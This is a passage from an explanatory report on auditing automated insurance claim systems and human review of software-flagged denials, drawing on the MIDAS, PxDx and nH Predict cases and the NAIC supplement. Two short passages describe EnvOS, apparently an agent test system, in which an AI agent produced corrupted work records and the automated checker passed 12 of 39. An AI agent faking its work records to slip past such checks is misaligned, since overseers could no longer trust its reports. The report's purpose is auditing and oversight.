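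Insurance regulators from several US states examined how Allstate used the Colossus program. They wanted to know whether the company had tuned it with incomplete or altered data. They found inconsistencies in how Allstate managed the software, but did not find that the company had systematically underpaid injury claims. In an October 2010 settlement, Allstate agreed to pay $10 million, tune the program more consistently, audit its use and tell claimants that it might use the program.

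The settlement is therefore evidence of weak control over tuning, but it doesn't prove a general scheme to underpay. To investigate underpayment, an auditor would need the full list of past settlements, including those the insurer left out, and its reasons for leaving them out. The auditor could then tune the program again with the full list and compare the new suggestions with what people received.

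### MIDAS and the missing answers

Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MIDAS, for its public unemployment insurance in October 2013. The software compared people's benefit claims with wage reports from employers to look for signs of fraud. For almost two years, it could issue a fraud finding without an employee reviewing the case. People found to have committed fraud had to repay their benefits, with interest and penalties of up to four times the amount.

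One fault was that MIDAS could take the pay employers reported for a whole quarter and spread it evenly over the weeks. If a worker earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, the system would assign about $462 to every week, including the seven weeks without work. The worker would seem to have hidden earnings while claiming benefits.

The next fault was that the system could treat a case as fraud by default if the person didn't answer a questionnaire. The agency allowed ten days for an answer but often sent the questionnaire to an online account that the person no longer used, so a missing answer might mean only that the person had never seen the questions.

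The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, with these approximate results:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,200 | 85% |
| Software with some employee involvement | 22,600 | 44% |
| All | 62,800 | 70% |

The 93 percent error rate that news reports often give comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered about 22,400 findings made by software alone.

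The agency reviewed all the findings, not a sample, so the results have no sampling error. But the agency was judging its own work, and the 70 percent is a share of fraud findings, not of all benefit claims. The review also can't show how much fraud the system missed. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so employee involvement may not explain the whole difference between 85 and 44 percent.

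An auditor could have found both faults without testing a complex model. Submitting a test claim for a made-up worker who lost a job mid-quarter would have revealed the error in the wage calculation. Counting the fraud findings that followed an unanswered questionnaire would have shown how often the system decided cases by default.

### Mapping the path and reconciling totals

A system audit starts with a map of every route a claim can take. For each stage, the auditor lists the inputs, outputs, software version, settings and who can change those settings. The map should also show what happens when a document is missing or a program doesn't respond, since defaults often take effect at those points.

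The auditor should base the map on the logs and on observing employees at work, not just on the insurer's manual. Imsirovic described how insurers add a tool to an existing process as a trial, more people start using it, and nobody updates the process around it. The manual may then describe a process that no longer exists.

Next, the auditor checks that the number of claims leaving each stage matches the number entering the next. The invented insurer's totals might look like this:

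| Check | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Closed claims, from 900 open at the start of the year plus 50,400 new notices minus 1,250 still open at the end | 50,050 | 50,000 |
| Routing results for closed claims | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Human decisions on flagged claims | 4,625 | 4,625 |
| Bank payments for approved claims | 45,850 | 45,838 |

Fifty claims have a notice but no decision, and 12 approved payments never reached the bank. Some of the 50 may be duplicate notices that an employee merged, but the auditor has to account for each one. A random sample of 200 notices would have an 18 percent chance of including any of the 50.

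Totals can match even when individual payments are wrong. If the payment software had missed 12 customers and paid 12 others twice, the bank's total would be correct. The auditor should therefore match individual claim numbers and amounts wherever possible.

### Tracing claims in both directions

The auditor then traces a sample of claims through the system. Tracing forward from the notice can reveal a claim that got lost or was held up waiting for a document the customer had already sent. An auditor who starts only from letters and payments will miss that claim, because it has neither.

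Tracing a payment or denial backwards can reveal a decision without a proper basis, as it did for the basement claim, or a payment with no notice of loss.

The sample should include every important route on the map. If only 30 claims a year go through a manual correction screen, the auditor should sample them separately.

### Testing changes and controls

A control is a step, such as a second approval for large payments, that should prevent or catch an error. The auditor can test it by trying to make the error in a copy of the system. For example, the auditor might send a payment without approval, remove the invoice from a claim or change the policy limit after an agent has read it. The test claim has to go through the whole chain, including the letter and the payment calculation.

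The auditor also has to check that the test works. If the policy limit never changed in the EnvOS experiment, or changed before the agent saw the old one, an error by the agent would mean something different. Kadu and colleagues therefore checked each change, and whether the task was still solvable, before running a model. These checks and later reviews found 11 defects in the test system, including seven in code that had already scored a model's work.

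To check changes to the live system, the auditor samples the change log and looks for each change's approval and test results. This won't reveal unrecorded changes, so the auditor can also compare the full settings on two dates and look for differences without a log entry.

### Comparing outcomes before and after a change

The last step is to check whether each change had the intended effect. A stable denial rate can be a sign of a fault, as it was with the endorsement fault. The insurer should have started paying claims for backed-up drains as customers renewed their policies under the 2025 edition, but the denial rate for these claims stayed the same.

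When a denial rate does change, the software may not be the reason. Suppose half of the invented insurer's claims start going through a vendor's new document reader. Their denial rate rises from 8.3 to 10.3 percent in the next quarter, but a storm has also brought in more uncovered flood claims. Among the claims that still use the old reader, the rate rises from 8.3 to 9.3 percent. The estimated effect of the new reader is

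(10.3 − 8.3) − (9.3 − 8.3) = 1 percentage point

This assumes the storm affected both groups equally. With 6,250 claims in each group per quarter, the margin of error is also about 1.4 points, so the true effect could be zero. The auditor would have to read denials from both groups to find out whether the new reader caused errors.

### Cost, access and vendor secrecy

Tracing 300 claims at two hours each would take one auditor 600 hours, or about 15 working weeks, not counting the time for totals and controls. A small insurer could save time by starting with the routes that lead to denials and the changes made in the past year, but it might miss an older fault.

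The auditor needs access to the claims system, policy records, bank payments and mailing records, which are often held by several departments and companies. Even with full access, it can be hard to trace a wrong decision to one cause. In the basement claim, the outdated list caused the denial, but the reviewer could have opened the policy and the insurer could have updated the list.

Vendors may refuse to share their code, settings or test results. Mondaq's *Blue Cross Advocates For Less Regulation Of AI By States* reports that the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, which represents US health insurers, asked regulators to narrow their questions about AI so that its members would not breach confidentiality agreements with vendors. Imsirovic warned that a vendor's change can alter how a system behaves even if the insurer changes nothing. If many insurers use the same vendor, the same fault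 could affect all of them, but each would see only its own claims.

Secrecy is a better reason to withhold code than to withhold decision records. An auditor who has complete decision records and the dates of changes can trace most claims. The insurer should secure access to both in the contract, because it will have less power to demand them after something goes wrong.

Automated audit tools make mistakes too. In one test of EnvOS, a separate AI agent created 39 corrupted records of agents' work. EnvOS caught 25, accepted 12 as clean, and rejected 3 of 16 valid records. The researchers dispute some of the expected answers, so these aren't exact error rates. An auditor who uses such a tool should still read some of the files it has passed.

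### What US regulators ask in the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement

The NAIC's questionnaire for state examiners covers only part of a system audit. Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* lists the twelve states in the 2026 pilot: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that these states used the questionnaire with companies selling property, life and health insurance, in market conduct and financial examinations and less formal inquiries.

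The questionnaire has four parts, called exhibits. This table uses version 5.0, from August 2026, in NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*:

| Exhibit | What examiners ask for | What they might learn about the endorsement fault |
|---|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems and models in each part of the business, and a list of models | The insurer uses a routing model for claims |
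| B | How the insurer governs AI, including how it finds errors, oversees vendors and tracks complaints | Whether the insurer has a process that could have caught the fault |
| C | Details of high-risk models, including version, purpose, vendor, limitations and testing | The routing model's test results |
| D | The data behind the models, such as aerial images, income and weather | Probably nothing, because the list doesn't mention policy wording |

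According to a staff summary of changes to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, the list of models in Exhibit A was only implied before the pilot. The pilot also led the NAIC to add questions about explaining models and overseeing vendors' models.

None of the exhibits includes a request for a sample of claim files, which examiners select and read under the existing *Market Regulation Handbook*. In the NAIC's example, an examiner looking into claims practices may learn from Exhibit A that the insurer's AI falls outside the examination, and then use only the handbook. According to Legal 500, version 7.0, from November, also contains no standards for fieldwork and refers examiners to the existing handbooks. Several commenters had proposed formal rules of evidence, but the working group did not adopt them.

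This division avoids two sets of rules for the same examination. But an examiner could complete all four exhibits without checking a single decision, or find wrong denials in the files without learning which software caused them. Examiners should therefore use the list of models and the dates of changes to choose which claims to sample, and trace any errors back to the software.

Version 7.0 adds some questions that would help with a system audit. Examiners can ask which changes require new approval or testing, whether the people who validate a model are independent of its developers, and how the insurer learns about changes to a vendor's model. Exhibit D now covers only data for high-risk models.

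The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's autumn meeting. NAIC's *2026 Charges* (2026) lists the group's session there for 16 November. Legal 500's commentary, dated two days later, still describes the adoption as planned, so it doesn't establish whether the vote took place. An examiner should confirm the status of version 7.0 before citing it as adopted.

### Insurers' objections and regulators' answers

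In December 2025, eight trade associations representing life, health, property and reinsurance companies (ACLI, AHIP, APCIA, BCBSA, CAI, IRI, NAMIC and RAA) asked the NAIC to publish another draft for comment before the pilot. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* lists their other objections, including that the pilot was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, that it had no set duration and that states might penalise companies for what they found.

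The regulators addressed some of these concerns. A plan from NAIC (2026) scheduled an updated draft and public sessions for February and the pilot for March to September. But the plan left states free to take other regulatory action on AI, so it didn't protect companies from penalties. Hilton (2025) reports in *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* that Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, described the questionnaire as an optional way for regulators to understand what companies do and what controls they have. The complaint about one-sidedness is weak, since an examination would achieve little if insurers could decline to answer.

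Life insurers worried that questions about governance would create new legal duties. The working group's chair, Nathan Houdek, agreed to revise the wording, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test*. Version 5.0 states that the questions aren't intended to create new requirements. One letter in NAIC's *Combined Comments AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* suggested leaving the questions about data to the NAIC's privacy group, but the regulators kept those questions in Exhibit D.

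Confidentiality was a stronger objection, especially for inquiries outside a formal examination. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (2026) reports that regulators assured companies that existing law would protect their answers. The questionnaire tells regulators to cite the applicable confidentiality laws, but a company's protection still depends on which state is asking and under what authority.

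More than 20 comment letters on version 6.0 led to further changes. For example, insurers with their own AI inventory can ask examiners to accept it in place of Exhibit A. The regulators refused to exclude simpler predictive models automatically, and they kept questions about employees' unauthorized use of AI tools. But they removed a question about testing for proxy relationships, in which data such as a postal district stands in for a trait such as race. Examiners who suspect that software treats claims from some districts more strictly will now have to ask for those tests themselves.

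## How can an auditor tell whether human review was real?

An employee's name on a denial shows that a person issued it, but not that they considered the claim. To find out, the auditor checks what the reviewer saw, how long they took and whether they were free to disagree with the software. Experts then decide some of the same claims again. No single record is enough, because a reviewer who almost never disagrees with the software may be careless, or the software may almost never be wrong.

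### Does software deny claims?

UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters in July 2026 that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. Cigna and Aetna have taken a similar position, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. KFF reports that many insurers also pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials that involve clinical issues.

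Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners told TechTarget that this is technically true but leaves out routing. Software chooses which requests are approved automatically and which go to a clinician, and it affects the condition of the requests the clinician receives. Only requests sent to a clinician can be denied. Sutter's company handles billing for hospitals and doctors, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the description fits the invented insurer well.

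At that insurer, a person issues every denial. But leaving aside the endorsement fault, the insurer denies 80 percent of the valid claims that its routing model flags (1,900 of 2,375) and none of the valid claims that the model doesn't flag. What the reviewer is given matters too. The reviewer of the basement claim received a summary and a failed coverage check, with no sign that the check had used an old edition.

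The insurers' best reply is that someone has to choose which claims need a closer look, and that routing gets the simple ones approved faster. Sutter's own company is automating radiology authorizations with a national insurer, and reports answers within an hour and a 92 percent success rate. If reviewers decide flagged claims properly, a wrong flag only delays the customer, so the dispute depends on what reviewers do with the flags.

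### What the law requires of the reviewer

Nine US states had laws specifically about AI in health coverage decisions as of April 2026, according to a KFF count that Digital Health Insights cites. Older rules on who may deny a claim also apply when software is involved. These are some of the main ones:

| Insurance | Requirement | Evidence an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Health plans under California law | Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny care as medically unnecessary | The reviewer's licence and specialty, and signs that the reviewer made the judgement |
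| Health insurance in Arizona | A health care provider must independently review the request before the insurer denies it | The reviewer's own notes, and a list of documents opened before the denial |
| Medicare Advantage | A health care professional must review denials based on medical necessity, and the decision must rest on the individual patient's condition | The patient's clinical notes, and reasons that refer to them |
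| Medicaid plans run by private insurers | "An individual" with appropriate expertise must decide to deny a service | The reviewer's name and expertise |
| Employers' health plans | The review must be "full and fair" | The plan's promises about who decides, and proof that the insurer kept them |
| Home and motor insurance, in states that follow the NAIC's model law | The insurer must investigate reasonably before it refuses to pay | The policy and evidence that the reviewer consulted |

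Arizona's law was one of four that states passed in 2025 to stop insurers from using AI to deny care, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). The Medicare Advantage guidance lets an insurer use AI to predict how long a patient will need care, but not as the sole basis for ending that care. Holland & Knight's *Regulation of AI in Healthcare Utilization Management and Prior Authorization Increases* (2024) lists clinical notes, the patient's history and the recommendations of the patient's doctor as the required basis for the decision.

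These rules are clearer about who must decide than about how much review the decision requires. The California provision sets no minimum review time and does not list the documents a reviewer must read. Federal regulators have not yet explained what a "full and fair" review means when an insurer uses AI. Most of the state laws cover only judgements about medical necessity, so they may not apply when an insurer denies a claim because the plan excludes the treatment.

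The state laws could also lose force. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Trump administration has since asked Congress to override many of them. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order can't override state laws by itself.

### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a process that Cigna has used to compare the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the two don't match under Cigna's coverage policy, the claim goes for sign-off to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer.

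Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, four months after the news organisation ProPublica reported on its denial process. They allege that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, in batches and without opening patient files, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

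Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side describes its case, Cigna says that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

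No court has yet decided how long the reviews took. When Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case in March 2025, he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Drozd's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Drozd also found that the alleged process would violate the California rule on who may deny care, and noted that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't oversee the algorithm.

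Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for the benefits themselves. According to Cigna, he did so because they couldn't point to anything in their plans that required coverage. The claim about the review process went ahead for three of the six patients. A denial can therefore be challenged for lack of proper review, even if nobody has shown that the outcome was wrong.

The other three patients lost that claim. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider, and that no such letters existed for these three. The patients argued that Cigna often hid its use of PxDx but offered no evidence, so Drozd found that PxDx had not processed their insurance claims. An auditor with access to Cigna's systems could check this more directly by comparing the letters with a log of every claim that PxDx processed.

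By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Under the schedule both sides proposed, written arguments on that request will continue until March 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

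### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital, by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built it. The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man with a fractured leg and ankle, sued in November 2023 because UnitedHealthcare had stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from a newsletter critical of health insurers, describes the main allegations. Their status varies:

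| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Insurers reversed about 90 percent of the denials that patients appealed | Allegation in the lawsuit |
| Only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed | Allegation in the lawsuit |
| In 2023, naviHealth set staff a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline | Reported from internal documents, with no court finding |
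| Insurers reversed 97 percent of naviHealth's denials of admission to nursing facilities that patients appealed | Finding by HHS OIG for June 2024, which doesn't mention nH Predict |
| UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions | Disputed, and the court has not decided |

According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the widely quoted "90% error rate" comes from the Lokken lawsuit, which bases it on the share of appealed denials that insurers reversed. Like other appeal figures, it doesn't measure the error rate for all denials. HHS OIG's 97 percent figure doesn't confirm the allegation, because it concerns refusals to admit patients to nursing facilities, while Lokken is about ending care that had already begun.

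A federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let the family argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract. The company's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce documents on several points that an auditor would also want to examine, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026):

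- how nH Predict works, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions
- the performance reviews, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend care after a hospital stay
- the work of the company's internal AI Review Board on nH Predict
- the savings that UnitedHealth expected when it bought naviHealth.

The magistrate judge set 2017 as the start date for some of these documents, two years before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, so that the family could compare training, incentives and denials before and after. But the company did not have to produce the tool's source code, rules or data, because the contract claims concern how UnitedHealth used the tool.

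The order shows which documents UnitedHealth must hand over but not what they contain, and little of that material is public so far. In August 2026, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). As of October, the court had not decided whether the family could represent other patients.

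### Time, documents and reasons

A very short review time is strong evidence against a real review, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer read the file. If a reviewer spends ten seconds on each of nine claims and leaves the tenth open for an hour during lunch, the average is more than six minutes. The auditor should look at the times for individual claims and at what each decision required, since a reviewer may need only 20 seconds to confirm that a policy had lapsed.

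If a reviewer approves 500 denials with one click after ten minutes, the average is 1.2 seconds per claim, but the log can't show how the reviewer divided that time. The reviewer may have examined some claims properly and others not at all.

The list of opened documents is often more useful. The reviewer of the basement claim had the file open for six minutes, which seems reasonable for a simple claim, but opened only the summary and the failed coverage check. Without opening the policy, the reviewer couldn't have found the error. An opened document may still go unread, though, and some systems open every document automatically when an employee selects a claim.

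Written reasons can show that the reviewer considered something missing from the software's recommendation. If 300 denials contain the same sentence, the auditor should check whether the reviewers copied it from the recommendation. The sentence may still be right if all 300 policies had the same exclusion. Varied and detailed reasons are also weak evidence of real review, since a language model can write a different paragraph for each claim.

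### Authority, workload and incentives

A reviewer may be allowed to overrule the software but find it difficult to do so. If accepting a recommended denial takes one click, but paying the claim requires a written explanation and a supervisor's approval, a tired reviewer has a good reason to agree with the software. The auditor should carry out both actions in a test copy of the system and count the steps, then check how often supervisors reversed reviewers who had disagreed with the software.

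To check the workload, the auditor multiplies the number of flagged claims by the time a proper review takes. At 30 minutes each, the invented insurer's 4,625 flagged claims need about 2,300 hours of review a year. If the insurer pays for only 800 hours, reviewers have an average of about ten minutes per claim. Some claims are quick to review, so this doesn't prove that any particular decision was careless, but reviewers can't be spending 30 minutes on most claims.

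Incentives are hard to judge from a single number. naviHealth's reported target was to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. Staff would have had almost no room to disagree with the prediction if the target applied to each patient, but if it applied to the average of many patients, they could have extended one stay and shortened another. The auditor therefore needs the target's exact wording and should compare decisions from before and after the insurer introduced it.

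### How often people follow wrong advice

Experiments in medicine have found that even specialists often accept wrong advice from software. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale, with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The radiologists gave the correct rating this often:

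| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group made the wrong decision more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A law that requires a qualified reviewer is therefore useful but doesn't guarantee an independent decision.

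In *Automation bias*, a review of studies mostly from health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) combined results from several experiments and found that wrong advice made people 26 percent more likely to decide incorrectly than no advice did. This effect is much smaller than the gaps in the mammography experiment, partly because people also make mistakes without advice.

Given these two results, it is unsafe to assume that a reviewer will catch the software's mistakes, so the insurer should measure how often its own reviewers do. Neither result provides an error rate for insurance reviewers, who do different work and may have more time.

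### Planted claims and hidden recommendations

The most direct test is to give reviewers claims that the auditor knows carry a wrong recommendation. Suppose the auditor adds 50 valid but wrongly flagged claims to the reviewers' normal work, and the reviewers correct ten. The estimated correction rate is 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10 to 34 percent. The auditor must also add correctly flagged claims that the policy doesn't cover, because otherwise a reviewer who paid every claim would get a perfect score. The insurer has to block any letters and payments that the test claims generate.

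Reviewers may recognise claims that an auditor has planted to test them, for example because the customer has no earlier history. The planted errors may also be too obvious. If reviewers notice that a policy marked as lapsed is clearly still active, that doesn't show whether they could find an outdated endorsement.

Planting many errors can make reviewers more alert than usual. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching images for a target object missed it 7 percent of the time when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent of the time when only 1 percent did. The auditor should therefore spread the planted claims over several months and keep the share of wrong flags close to normal.

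The auditor can also hide the software's recommendation from some reviewers. Suppose the insurer randomly divides 400 flagged claims into two equal groups. Reviewers who see the flag and the software's reasons deny 90 percent, and reviewers who see only the original documents deny 55 percent. The recommendation then raises the denial rate by 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8, which shows that reviewers rely on it heavily. Experts still have to decide the claims again to determine which group is right, since the software may have found something that the second group missed.

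### The same model with better reviewers

The override rate is the share of software recommendations that reviewers change. It is easy to calculate from the logs, but it depends on both the software and the people:

override rate = w × c + (1 − w) × f

Here w is the share of flags that are wrong, c is the share of wrong flags that reviewers correct, and f is the share of correct flags that they overrule. At the invented insurer, 51 percent of flags are wrong and reviewers correct one in five of those. If they never overrule a correct flag, the override rate is 10 percent. The rate would be the same if only 10 percent of flags were wrong and reviewers corrected all of them.

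Better reviewers would change the invented insurer's results without any change to the model:

| Wrong flags that reviewers correct | Override rate | Wrongful denials | All denials | Share of denials that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in five | 10% | 1,900 | 4,150 | 46% |
| Four in five | 41% | 475 | 2,725 | 17% |
| All | 51% | 0 | 2,250 | 0% |

A model audit would give the same 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity in all three cases.

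Setting reviewers a target of 41 percent based on this table would be a mistake, because they could reach it by overruling flags at random. They would then pay about 920 uncovered claims and still wrongly deny about 1,400 valid ones. To find out whether the overrides are right, the auditor has to draw separate random samples of the flags reviewers accepted and the flags they overruled. Experts then have to decide the claims in both samples without seeing the original result.

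Comparing reviewers' override rates can show an auditor whose work to check first. If ten reviewers each receive about 460 flagged claims at random and all work the same way, nearly all should have override rates between about 7 and 13 percent. A reviewer at 2 percent may be approving the software's recommendations without reading the files, while one at 30 percent may be the only one checking the policies, or may be too generous. But if the insurer sends the hardest claims to its most experienced staff, the rates will differ even if everyone works equally well.

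### Human review in version 7.0 of the Supplement

The NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement now includes guidance on human review. According to Legal 500, version 7.0 asks regulators to consider these points, especially for agents:

- whether the reviewer has real authority to reverse, change or escalate a decision, and whether overrides actually happen and leave a record
- whether the reviewer has the experience and qualifications to evaluate how well the AI tool performs
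- whether the design of the review supports effective oversight, and whether measures such as override and escalation rates show that it works.

The guidance requires more than a person's signature on each denial. The second point also goes beyond the health insurance laws, which concern a reviewer's medical knowledge. A surgeon may be qualified to judge whether a patient needs an operation but not know when the software tends to be wrong.

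Examiners should take the most care in interpreting override rates, which don't show how many wrong flags reviewers missed. The invented insurer could truthfully answer that its reviewers have authority and overrule the software hundreds of times a year, and that it records every override. An examiner might accept its 10 percent override rate as proof of effective oversight, even though 46 percent of the denials are wrong. The examiner should ask how many of the flags were wrong and, if the insurer doesn't know, have experts re-decide a random sample of the flagged claims.
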